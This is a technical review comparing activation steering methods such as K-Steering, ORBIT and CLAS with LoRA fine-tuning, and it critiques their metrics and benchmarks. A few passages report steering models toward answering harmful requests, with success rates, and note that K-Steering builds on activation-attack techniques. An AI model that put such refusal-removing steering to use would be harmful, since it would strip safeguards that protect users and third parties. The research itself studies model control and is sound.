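K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduce, has no separate vector for each attribute. It trains one small neural network to recognise K tones from an activation, then moves the activation in the direction that makes this classifier see the wanted tones:

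L(h) = −(average logit of the tones to show) + (average logit of the tones to avoid)

h' = h − α∇L(h)

Here ∇L(h) is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the steering strength.

K-Steering's classifier has two hidden layers with ReLUs, so the gradient, and with it the steering direction, can change from one activation to the next. The method could therefore work in cases where no fixed vector does. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same for every activation, and K-Steering would add a fixed vector equal to the average weight vector of the wanted tones minus that of the unwanted tones.

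The loss depends only on averages, so it can improve even when one target tone becomes weaker. For example, it improves if the logits of two target tones go from 2 and 2 to 9 and 1. Luke reports a similar effect in *Steering language models in multiple directions*, the forum post that first described K-Steering. With three target tones, one would sometimes "vanish". This happened in most combinations with CAA and occasionally with K-Steering.

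GPT-4o-mini generated two sets of test questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that can be answered in any of six tones, such as expert, casual, empathetic and concise. DebateMix has 978 debate questions for ten styles of argument, such as drawing an analogy or conceding a minor point before turning to a stronger one. The baselines were CAA, with the attributes' separate vectors averaged, and deep causal transcoding (DCT), which finds 256 candidate vectors without labels. For each method and combination of attributes, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the text coherent.

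The score is the average rise in the probability of the target tones, according to another classifier. These are the results on ToneBank:

| Target tones | Method | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | DCT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | DCT | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
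| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | DCT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In Oozeer and colleagues' tests, K-Steering beats both baselines except for one tie and one loss, to CAA on Mistral with two tones. They write that the tie is the only exception.

Much of the drop from one tone to three comes from how the score is calculated. Oozeer and colleagues describe a classifier whose probabilities add up to 1, so two target tones can average at most 0.5, and three at most 0.33. Without steering, the average over all combinations of six tones is 1/6, so the largest possible rises for one, two and three tones are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.17. K-Steering on OLMo achieves 44%, 63% and 54% of these, a larger share with two or three tones than with one. The table's scores can be used to compare methods within a row group, but not to compare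 one tone with three.

### A classifier that steers and a classifier that scores

K-Steering uses one classifier to steer and a second to measure success, both with the same architecture and the same kind of training, on separate data. The second classifier's scores also determine the layer at which to steer. Because K-Steering extends a technique for attacking models through their activations, it may find changes that raise the classifiers' scores but hardly show in the text. The second classifier may not detect this, since a change that fools one classifier often fools another with similar training.

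The forum post shows how large the effect might be. Its scoring classifier read the same layer that K-Steering had just changed. For the casual and cautious tones together, the average probability was 0.12 without steering, 0.33 with CAA and 0.99 with K-Steering. These figures aren't on the same scale as the table's, because an average of 0.99 over two tones is possible only if the classifier rates each tone separately. Luke warned that this kind of measurement might be less reliable than one based on the output or the last layer. In the later paper, where the scoring classifier reads the last layer, K-Steering scores 0.17 and CAA 0.12 on two tones in Llama 3.2 3B.

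Oozeer and colleagues then checked the classifier against a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, in 15 settings, each a combination of model, dataset and number of targets. In each setting, they picked the combination of attributes where the classifier scores of K-Steering and CAA differed most, and had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 answers from each method. The classifier and the judge scored the same method higher in 10 of the 15 settings.

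Agreement in 10 of 15 settings is weak support, because chance alone would produce at least that much about 15% of the time. The judge and the classifier agreed in four out of five settings with one target and with two, but in only two out of five with three, where the method is supposed to help most. In 8 of the 15 settings, the judge's averages differed by 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Oozeer and colleagues chose the cases where the classifier showed the clearest difference, to test whether it was right in the extremes, so agreement on ordinary combinations is probably lower. The judge also gave one rating for all the targets together, so nobody counted how many answers showed every target.

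K-Steering lost its advantage over CAA when both methods steered at all layers of Llama 3.2 3B and a judge scored the text directly. On six random pairs of debate styles, one to show and one to avoid, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and CAA 0.78. K-Steering did better in a small test of side effects on 171 MMLU questions. With K-Steering, the model's average accuracy was the same as without steering for one, two and three tones, while with CAA it fell by up to 4.5 points.

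### A rotation in a shared subspace: ORBIT

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, extend Angular Steering to several attributes without training anything. For each attribute they compute a plane from contrastive pairs. Its first axis is the difference of means and its second is the main direction in which the pair differences vary, after removing the part along the first axis. At each token, ORBIT then works as follows:

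1. Combine the planes of all target attributes into one subspace, which has at most 2K dimensions. (This needs doing only once per set of attributes.)
2. Compute the reading of each attribute along its first axis. If it is positive, the attribute's gate is zero. If it is negative, the gate equals its size.
3. Add up the first axes, each multiplied by its gate, and rescale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction.
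4. Take the part of the activation inside the subspace and turn it until it points in the target direction, keeping its length.
5. Put it back together with the part outside the subspace, which has not changed.

In the two-attribute example, with only the first axes in the subspace, both readings start at −1, so both gates are 1 and the target direction is halfway between u₁ and u₂. ORBIT's rotation brings both readings to exactly the target values of +1, without anyone having to choose a strength.

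A token that already has one of the attributes is harder to steer. Suppose its reading is −1 for concise and +1 for expert, and the cosine between the two tones is −0.45, as Ghasemi and colleagues measured in the middle of Llama 3.2 3B. Only the gate for concise is open, so ORBIT rotates the whole part inside the subspace toward concise. The concise reading rises to 1.17, but the expert reading drops from 1 to −0.53. The gate stops ORBIT from pushing toward an attribute that is already there, but the rotation can still weaken that attribute. ORBIT steers twice in every layer, so the next step can push the expert tone up again, weakening the concise tone.

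Rotation alone is often too weak, so the main experiments also include what Ghasemi and colleagues call a boost. They project each attribute's difference of means onto the attribute's plane and add the result with a strength that depends on the gate. The projection changes nothing because the difference of means is the first axis of that plane, so the boost is ordinary CAA with a gate, applied at every layer.

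The comparison used five tones from ToneBank, in every combination of one, two or three. GPT-4o-mini rated each target tone from 0 to 10.

| Model | Target tones | No steering | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 | 7.03 |
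| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 5.21 | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |

ORBIT performs best when steering one or two tones. With three, CAA is slightly ahead on two of the three models. ORBIT steers at all layers here and CAA at only one, so part of ORBIT's lead may come from the additional layers rather than from rotation. In the PSR experiments, steering at all layers made far more difference than the gate did.

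The average rating of unsteered answers rises from about 3.9 to 5.2 as the number of tones goes from one to three. It should stay about the same, because every tone appears equally often in the combinations. The judge apparently rates a tone higher when it also rates others, which leaves less room for steering to show an improvement.

This also makes another test hard to interpret. With all five tones as targets on Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 4.90, CAA 4.58 and K-Steering 4.15. Ghasemi and colleagues don't report a score for unsteered answers in this test. Unsteered answers scored 5.16 with three tones, so although ORBIT scored highest here, it may be that none of the three methods improved on unsteered answers.

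K-Steering's poor results also need a caveat, because Ghasemi and colleagues searched for its strength between 1 and 32, while Oozeer and colleagues searched up to 1,024. Luke had found that strengths of about 50 on Llama 3.2 3B and 500 on Qwen2 1.5B left the text coherent, though the right value depends on how many inputs the code processes together. On Qwen2.5 7B, K-Steering changed neither the tones nor the coherence of the text, as one would expect if the strengths tried were far too low. The classifier in this comparison was also smaller and was trained for 5 rounds instead of 30.

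### Joint success and its substitutes

Ghasemi and colleagues report a "joint success rate", which is the average fraction of target tones that improved, not the fraction of answers in which all of them improved. For two tones on Llama 3.2 3B, the rate is 55% for ORBIT, 49% for CAA and 23% for K-Steering. A rate of 55% could mean that both tones improved in 55% of the answers and neither in the rest, or that both improved in 10% and exactly one in the other 90%. With three tones, ORBIT's rate is 48%, which is possible even if no answer improved on all three.

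A second, stricter measure, geometric gain, is the geometric mean of the changes in the individual tones, and it counts as positive only if every tone improved. With three tones, ORBIT's average geometric gain stays positive, at 0.02, 0.59 and 0.24 on the three models, while CAA's is slightly negative on each. Ghasemi and colleagues report that on Llama 3.2 3B, the tone that did worst with ORBIT gained 2.89 points with one target and 0.29 with two, but lost 0.99 with three, exactly as much as with CAA. This contradicts their conclusion that all targeted attributes improve simultaneously.

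Raising one tone while suppressing its opposite, such as casual and expert, is an easier test. The judge rates answers as more expert when they use technical vocabulary and a formal register, so almost any change that makes an answer more casual also makes it less expert. On Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT raised the casual rating from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowered the expert rating from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

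Ghasemi and colleagues also retested MAT-Steer on HelpSteer, using 500 prompts and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They aimed to make answers more helpful, more coherent and less verbose, and GPT-4o rated the answers on each attribute from 0 to 4. They ran ORBIT without its boost.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
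| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-Steer made all three attributes worse, despite its wins in Nguyen and colleagues' test. This may be partly because its layer setting came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the higher verbosity is consistent with the suspicion that an average which rewards length had inflated its earlier scores. ORBIT's rotation did no harm but had little effect. Helpfulness hardly changed, and verbosity fell by 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 4.

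Neither ORBIT nor K-Steering was compared on ToneBank with a prompt that asks for the same two or three tones, so it is unclear what score is possible. Some tones may be incompatible, such as being as brief as possible and acknowledging the reader's feelings at length.

### Language combined with conciseness

The language of an answer and its length can clearly coexist. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined these two attributes by plain addition, without gates or rotations, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. They suspected that earlier attempts at addition had failed because the layers and strengths were badly chosen.

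The language vector is the difference between the mean for sentences in the target language and the mean for English sentences, with 260 sentences per language and nine target languages. The conciseness vector comes from 540 pairs of prompts, one with an added request such as "Be concise" and one without. Kang and colleagues rescaled both vectors to length 1 and tested each alone at four layers and five strengths. Language worked best in early layers and conciseness nearer the middle. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they then added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6, the same settings that had worked for each alone.

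The evaluation covers 70 answers per language and uses three measures. Language success is the share of answers that a language detector assigns to the target language with more than 95% probability. Conciseness is the fraction by which an answer is shorter, in tokens, than the baseline answer. Relevance is a judge model's rating. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three averages.

By this measure, adding the two vectors generally did worse on average than a prompt such as "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." The results also varied a lot between languages, and were weakest in Llama 3.1 8B and strongest in Qwen2.5 14B. Some of the variation between languages may come from the tokenizer, which uses more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. Compared with an English baseline, an answer with half the content but 1.5 times as many tokens per word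 would count as only 25% shorter.

This score doesn't measure joint success either, because it averages each attribute over all answers before combining them. Suppose half of the answers are in German and full length, and the other half are in English and 90% shorter. Language success is 0.5 and conciseness is 0.45. If all answers are relevant, the overall score is 3/(1/0.5 + 1/0.45 + 1) = 0.57, even though no answer is both German and short.

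A poor answer can meet the criteria for success that Kang and colleagues use. In one example they list as a success, the question was how vaccinations protect individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is. The steered answer is in German, very short and ungrammatical, and it doesn't mention herd immunity.

### Whether overlap explains the results

Kang and colleagues found that their language and conciseness vectors are almost perpendicular in all but the late layers, where the cosine is slightly positive. They suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to be added successfully, and that the overlap in late layers could explain why this pair was unreliable. They also report, as a preliminary finding, that languages with larger drops relative to steering language alone tended to have cosines further from zero.

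Overlap in the late layers doesn't explain this result well, because the vectors were added at the early and middle layers, where their cosine similarity was close to zero. The result is easier to read as a counterexample to the idea that adding vectors works whenever the attributes are compatible and the vectors barely overlap. A prompt could produce short answers in the target language, so the attributes are compatible, but adding their vectors still did worse than the prompt. The strengths were chosen for each vector alone and may have been wrong for the two together.

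MAT-Steer gives a second reason to doubt that overlap is the main obstacle. Nguyen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 61.9 |
| Without the penalty on overlap between vectors | 59.7 |
| Without rescaling to the original length | 59.9 |
| Without the penalty on gates for bad examples | 58.1 |
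| Without the penalty on gates for good examples | 57.4 |

Allowing the vectors to overlap lowered the score by 2.2 points, and letting the gates open on activations that were already good lowered it by twice as much. The test covers only one of the three attributes, so it doesn't measure how overlap affects the balance among them.

The moderate overlap in ToneBank supports the same conclusion. Ghasemi and colleagues report cosines from −0.45, for concise with expert, to 0.46, for casual with empathetic. By the formula for two readings, a cosine of −0.45 requires a shift of length 1.91, which is 35% longer than the 1.41 required for perpendicular directions. That would make steering worse, but it is not enough to make it fail. For this pair, ORBIT raised the concise rating by 0.63 points and the expert rating by 0.19. Averaging two separate rotations, with no shared subspace, raised them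 by 0.38 and 0.19.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026) reports that both the effect of steering and the coherence of the text fall as traits are added. This seems to conflict with three papers that each announce successful control of several attributes. Most of the conflict disappears once one looks at absolute effects instead of the ranking of methods. Averaged over the three models in the ToneBank comparison, the gains over unsteered answers were:

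| Target tones | CAA | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With three tones, both methods keep only 19% of the gain they had with one. Coherence stays nearly level because Ghasemi and colleagues chose each strength to keep it so. If the strength per attribute were constant, the text would get worse as the total push grew. Krasheninnikov and Krueger's toy networks also became harder to steer with fixed vectors as the task got more difficult, and adding attributes was one way to make it more difficult.

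A limit on the total push can't account for the whole drop, since each of three perpendicular directions would still get 58% of it. The judge's higher ratings for unsteered answers explain some more of the drop. The rest could come from tones that don't fit together in one answer. The cosine between their vectors is misleading here because it can predict failure without causing it. If concise and expert answers require opposite changes to the text, their vectors will point in partly opposite directions, and steering toward both will fail because one answer can't satisfy both.

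To separate the effect of overlap between steering vectors from that of conflict between the attributes themselves, one could first use prompts to find pairs of attributes that a model can show together. One could then match the pairs for how well each vector works alone, and compare pairs whose vectors overlap a lot with pairs whose vectors overlap little. The score would have to be the share of answers that show both attributes.

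## Steering and fine-tuning compared on the same training data

A developer with a set of formal answers can use them to find a steering vector or to fine-tune the model's weights. A fair comparison uses the same examples and training signal for both methods, tunes them equally carefully, and measures their side effects in the same way. Knowing what fine-tuning can do that an activation change cannot also helps when comparing their scores.

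### The activation change that copies a fine-tuned model

Suppose someone has already fine-tuned a model to answer formally. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, define an idealized activation change, which they call the oracle:

oracle = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

The oracle is the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, so adding it to the original activation reproduces the fine-tuned one exactly. Computing it requires the fine-tuned model, and it differs from token to token, so a practical method has to approximate it with something simpler. The fixed vector that minimizes mean squared error is the oracle's average over all tokens, and the remaining error is the oracle's variance. A change that depends linearly on the activation can capture some of that variation.

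How close it comes depends partly on where the change takes place. Each block of a transformer adds the output of an attention layer to the residual stream, then the output of a small network called an MLP. In most current models the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. When fine-tuning changes W_g or W_u slightly, the effect on m has the same form as the effect of a small change to h. Changing W_d adds the term (ΔW_d)m, which has no counterpart when the steering takes place before the MLP. Steering the MLP's output can supply that term.

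But steering based only on the MLP's output leaves out attention's contribution. On a Llama 3.2 model, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole block's, depending on the layer. They therefore steer after the block has added the MLP's output to the residual stream.

There the steering function sees only the sum of the two parts. Adila and colleagues calculate how well a linear function of the sum can imitate a linear function of the MLP's output alone. The smallest relative squared error is

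Σ (share of pattern i) × sin²(θᵢ)

Each pattern describes how the desired change varies across examples, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the patterns present in the block's output. If 80% of the change has an angle of zero and 20% has an angle of 30 degrees, the error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. When there are fewer examples than activation dimensions, the error is usually zero because a linear map can fit almost any change, so the formula is informative only for larger datasets.

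Adila and colleagues conclude that linear changes are largely enough. They base this on Winogrande, a test in which the model picks the right word to fill a gap in a sentence. In Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, linear adapters were about as accurate as nonlinear ones. This is indirect evidence about the oracle, because two models can give the same answers with different activations.

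### What a linear change after the block cannot do

Suppose a block turns the number x into x + ReLU(x), and fine-tuning doubles the weight on the ReLU. A developer who steers after the block can multiply the output by 1.5 to get the same result for x = 1, but this also changes the result for x = −1:

| Input | Original block | After fine-tuning | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
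| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

No linear function of the original output gives the fine-tuned column, even with a constant added. Fine-tuning can't reproduce every steering result either, because changing the weight on the ReLU has no effect at x = −1, where the ReLU is zero, while steering can change the result there.

Steering and fine-tuning also differ in how they can affect attention. Fine-tuning may teach the model to retrieve a name it previously ignored in an earlier sentence. If the current activation contains no information about the name, steering cannot add it by applying a function to that activation, however flexible the function. Steering an earlier layer could still help indirectly, by causing attention to retrieve the name.

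Training both weight updates and activation changes might work better than training either alone if the two do different things. Adila and colleagues found that the two tended to learn the same directions, so they forced those directions to be perpendicular. Across nine combinations of model and task, this joint method scored highest in three and tied for first in two. Its largest lead was 0.6 points, so the practical benefit looks small.

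### Six tasks with thousands of examples

Adila and colleagues then trained their adapter, h' = h + W₂φ(W₁h), at rank 8 in every layer and compared it with other methods on six tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and nested list operations. In most of these experiments φ leaves its input unchanged, so the adapter is linear. The table shows average accuracy relative to full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

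| Model | Post-block adapter | LoRA | ReFT | One trained vector per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

LoRA did better than the adapter on all six tasks with Qwen, although Adila and colleagues write that their adapter "consistently outperforms" LoRA. On Gemma, the adapter's lead comes entirely from the list operations task, where LoRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. Over the other five tasks, LoRA averages 0.4 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter averages 0.7 points below it.

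This comparison of accuracy is reasonably fair. Each method was trained on the same examples, using whichever of five learning rates did best on validation data. LoRA had about ten times as many trained parameters as the adapter. Full fine-tuning was run only once per task and the other methods five times, so small differences between it and the others are uncertain. Adila and colleagues did not measure side effects in any depth, and they tested tasks with right answers rather than attributes such as tone.

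They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers, and had a judge model compare its free-text answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The fully fine-tuned model won 11.5% of the comparisons, the nonlinear adapter 11.3%, the linear one 11.0% and the better LoRA version 10.5%. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so these differences don't establish a ranking.

The single trained vectors in the last column of the table are a form of fixed-vector steering. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) report that training one vector per layer with reinforcement learning matched full reinforcement-learning fine-tuning on mathematics, while adding only about 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. This result doesn't show that extracted vectors such as CAA's can replace fine-tuning, because training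 can find any direction that raises the reward, whereas an extracted vector depends only on how the example activations differ.

### From LoRA to a vector, and from a vector to the weights

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert trained LoRA updates into steering vectors. They multiply an update by a strength s, calculate how fast each activation initially changes as s rises from zero, and average this rate over a dataset to get the steering vector.

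The conversion introduces two errors because it keeps only the initial rate of change and averages that rate across inputs. Suppose the LoRA update moves one coordinate by 2s + 2s² on one input and by 4s + 2s² on another. The initial rates are 2 and 4, so the vector moves the coordinate by 3s on both. At s = 0.1 the vector gives 0.3, close to the correct 0.22 and 0.42. At s = 1 it gives 3, when the correct values are 4 and 6. Dropping the squared terms makes the result 2 too low on both inputs, and averaging the rates makes it 1 too high on the first input and 1 too low on the second.

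Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors. The first grows with the square of the strength and with the curvature of the activations as s changes. The second depends on how much the initial rate varies between inputs. Their method HeRD-Merging combines several LoRA updates and adds correction matrices, which it scales to keep both errors small without losing the combined behaviours.

Steering vectors converted from LoRA updates reportedly control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. Part of that advantage may come from the gradient training behind the LoRA updates rather than from the conversion. A developer who uses these vectors still has to fine-tune the model, but gets a vector that is easy to add to others or switch off.

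Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, go the other way and turn a steering vector v into small edits to the weights. For each attention head or MLP neuron with output weights W, the edit is

ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u points along v and k along Wᵀv. The edit therefore strengthens or weakens whatever the component already writes along v, in proportion to the amount it writes for that input. The size of λ depends on the cosine between v and the component's average output. If the threshold is 0.1, a component with a cosine of 0.05 stays as it is, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets an edit proportional to 0.2. None of this requires training.

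Sun and colleagues report that, at matched performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit improves on the best steering baseline by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. These figures compare it only with other steering methods, not with fine-tuning. The steering vector is computed from both answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't, so a fair comparison would fine-tune on both kinds too, for instance through preference training.

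### Contextual steering with ten completions

The broadest comparison with little data comes from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. Their method, CLAS, computes the steering strength from the activation:

h' = h + (c·h + b)d

The direction d comes from a probe and stays fixed. Training adjusts only c and b to make the target answers more likely. The formula is PSR's gate without the ReLU, so the strength can also be negative. In one test, the model had to write a more negative version of a document in one field, a more positive version in the next, and an exact copy in a third. CLAS did this with a single sentiment direction in each layer. A fixed strength could not, because it pushes the whole answer toward the same sentiment.

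The main experiments cover 11 tasks, such as using overly complex vocabulary or translating a text, which the model must do without instructions in the prompt. CLAS, LoRA and ReFT were all trained at rank 1 on ten prompts with completions. CLAS also used up to 200 prompts per task to find the direction d, labelled only for whether they contain the concept. The next table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks. In the column "CLAS, random direction", d is a random vector, so this version uses no labelled prompts. The fixed-strength method uses the same directions as CLAS.

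| Model | CLAS | CLAS, random direction | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 72.4 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 63.1 | 73.8 | 75.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.9 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

With only the ten completions, CLAS performs about as well as LoRA on Qwen and much worse on the three Llama models. The labelled prompts therefore seem to account for its lead. (This test is harsh on CLAS because it substitutes a random direction, when a developer could try to extract one from the completions.) Hsu and colleagues point out that a label costs much less than a written answer. That is a good reason to use CLAS when labels are easy to get, but it doesn't show that CLAS learns more than LoRA from the same information.

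One task, making models answer harmful requests, also has a large effect on the averages. LoRA and ReFT scored between 0 and 2 on it, no higher than the unsteered model. Without that task, CLAS averages 83.5 and LoRA 82.9 on Llama 3.1 8B, and both LoRA and ReFT beat CLAS on Llama 3.2 1B.

Averaging over the four models instead shows how much the result depends on the target:

| Target | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
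| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 77.0 | 81.8 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| Positive sentiment | 87.5 | 86.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 76.0 | 42.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Translation | 65.0 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Answering harmful requests | 80.3 | 62.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Vocabulary is the closest of these tasks to tone, and steering with the ordinary fixed strength did best on it. An input-dependent strength helped much more with mathematics and translation, but fine-tuning did at least as well on those tasks. Each task has only 50 test prompts, so a difference of a few points for one model means little, but the gaps on vocabulary and translation are far too large to be due to chance.

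### More examples and better settings

Hsu and colleagues also increased the number of completions while keeping the same CLAS directions. Averaged over the four models and all 11 tasks, the results were:

| Completions | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

At 100 completions, LoRA and ReFT both beat CLAS on the two smaller Llama models. The change in results from 10 to 100 completions fits the pattern in Krasheninnikov and Krueger's toy networks, where simple methods did best with scarce data. In SteerScope's tests, however, the flexible A-PSR led the trained methods even with few examples.

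LoRA's drop at 450 examples is harder to explain by the amount of data, because more examples shouldn't make a well-tuned method worse. The training settings may be the cause. Hsu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.003 for rank-1 LoRA. Adila and colleagues searched for the best LoRA learning rate but tried none above 0.0015 on models with about a billion parameters, or above 0.0007 on the 4-billion-parameter model. They used a different rank and different data, so their search doesn't prove that 0.003 was too high.

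LoRA's score also depends on its rank. With ten completions and the harmful requests excluded, rank-4 LoRA scored 84.2 on Qwen, 5.4 points above rank 1 and close to CLAS's 86.3, but on Llama 3.1 8B, rank 4 scored 6.5 points below rank 1. If a developer could choose the best rank for each model, most of CLAS's lead over LoRA on Qwen would disappear.

Hsu and colleagues chose the strength for the fixed-strength baseline by generating answers at many strengths and keeping the one that scored highest with a judge model or on an exact-match test. This search took 3,910 seconds per task on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 195 seconds to train CLAS. When they instead trained one fixed strength per layer on the same ten completions as CLAS, the baseline's average score over the four models fell from 66 to 49. CLAS used the same directions and averaged 79, so its gain over fixed strengths comes from letting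 the strength depend on the input.

### Side effects at unequal strengths

To measure side effects, Hsu and colleagues steered each model toward one task and tested it on all 11, now with instructions in the prompts. Their averages include the target task, so a big intended gain can hide damage elsewhere. Leaving the target out gives these average changes over the other ten tasks and four models:

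| Steered toward | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step mathematics | −3 | −8 | −3 | −7 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −18 | −9 | −26 | −34 |
| Answering harmful requests | −17 | −8 | −64 | −58 |

In the last row, LoRA and ReFT didn't produce the target behaviour and ruined unrelated skills such as arithmetic, so the results reflect failed training more than a side effect of fine-tuning. LoRA raised the refusal score by 42 points and CLAS raised it by 32, so some of LoRA's extra damage may come from its stronger effect. Weakening the LoRA update until the two scores matched would show how much. Some of the losses are desirable, as when a model trained to refuse declines to summarise sexual content.

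A steering method can also use extra data to reduce its side effects. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study steering that adds a vector r to the queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads. The head compares its query with a key for each token, so steering changes the score of token j by

λ(r·kⱼ) / √d

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of dimensions in the head. If this amount were equal for all tokens, attention would stay the same. In practice it differs, and steering moves attention away from the few tokens that matter. On general tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention.

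Preventing every such shift doesn't work. When Luo and colleagues removed the parts of r that lie along the directions in which keys vary most, most of the steering effect was gone by the time those directions covered 20% of the variation. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts that move attention from important tokens to unimportant ones, and only in the heads most prone to this. They report that SKOP does 5 to 7 times less damage to other tasks and keeps over 95% of the steering effect.

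SKOP uses examples from general tasks, such as mathematics and instruction following, to find the important tokens. About 250 examples are enough for a substantial benefit. A comparison with LoRA on TruthfulQA should count these examples as training data at every data size. LoRA could use them too, for instance with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on them. If only SKOP uses them, it has information about what to preserve that LoRA lacks.

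### Where each has the advantage

The case for steering is strongest when a developer has many labelled examples, few written answers, and a simple target such as vocabulary. The extracted direction can also serve as a detector. In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS's directions identified the concept in a prompt with 95% accuracy on average across layers, compared with 72% for LoRA's directions and 67% for random ones. Part of this gap arises because Hsu and colleagues extracted the CLAS directions from probes trained for detection.

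LoRA also offers adjustable strength and easy removal, so these features give steering less of an advantage. Kunda and colleagues start from the fact that developers can scale LoRA updates and add them together, and an unmerged update is as easy to remove as steering.

Fine-tuning becomes a strong competitor to steering with about a hundred good answers, and for a skill such as translation it was already better with ten. It can change how the model combines information inside a layer, which a fixed vector or a linear change after the block can't always reproduce. Fine-tuning can also be easier to deploy. Sun and colleagues note that fast serving software usually runs a fixed sequence of computations, which makes it awkward to alter activations while the model runs. A LoRA update merged into the weights doesn't require altering them.

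## Whether test results carry over to new inputs and tasks

A good average test score doesn't guarantee that steering or fine-tuning will work on every new question, and a change of prompt, task or language can weaken the effect. In SteerScope, for example, most vectors learned from English examples lost part of their effect in other languages.

### Inputs that move away from the target

Suppose a formality vector at strength 1 changes the preference score on six two-option questions as follows:

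| Question | Letter of the formal answer | Change in preference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | 1.8 |
| 2 | B | 1.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 |
| 4 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | A | −0.3 |
| 6 | A | −0.5 |

The average change is 0.6, which multiplies the odds of the formal answer by about 1.8. But questions 5 and 6, a third of the total, moved toward the casual answer. The change averages 1.3 when the formal answer is B and −0.1 when it is A, and the letter accounts for 71% of the variance between questions. This vector mostly favours B, but the overall average doesn't show this because A and B are the formal answer equally often.

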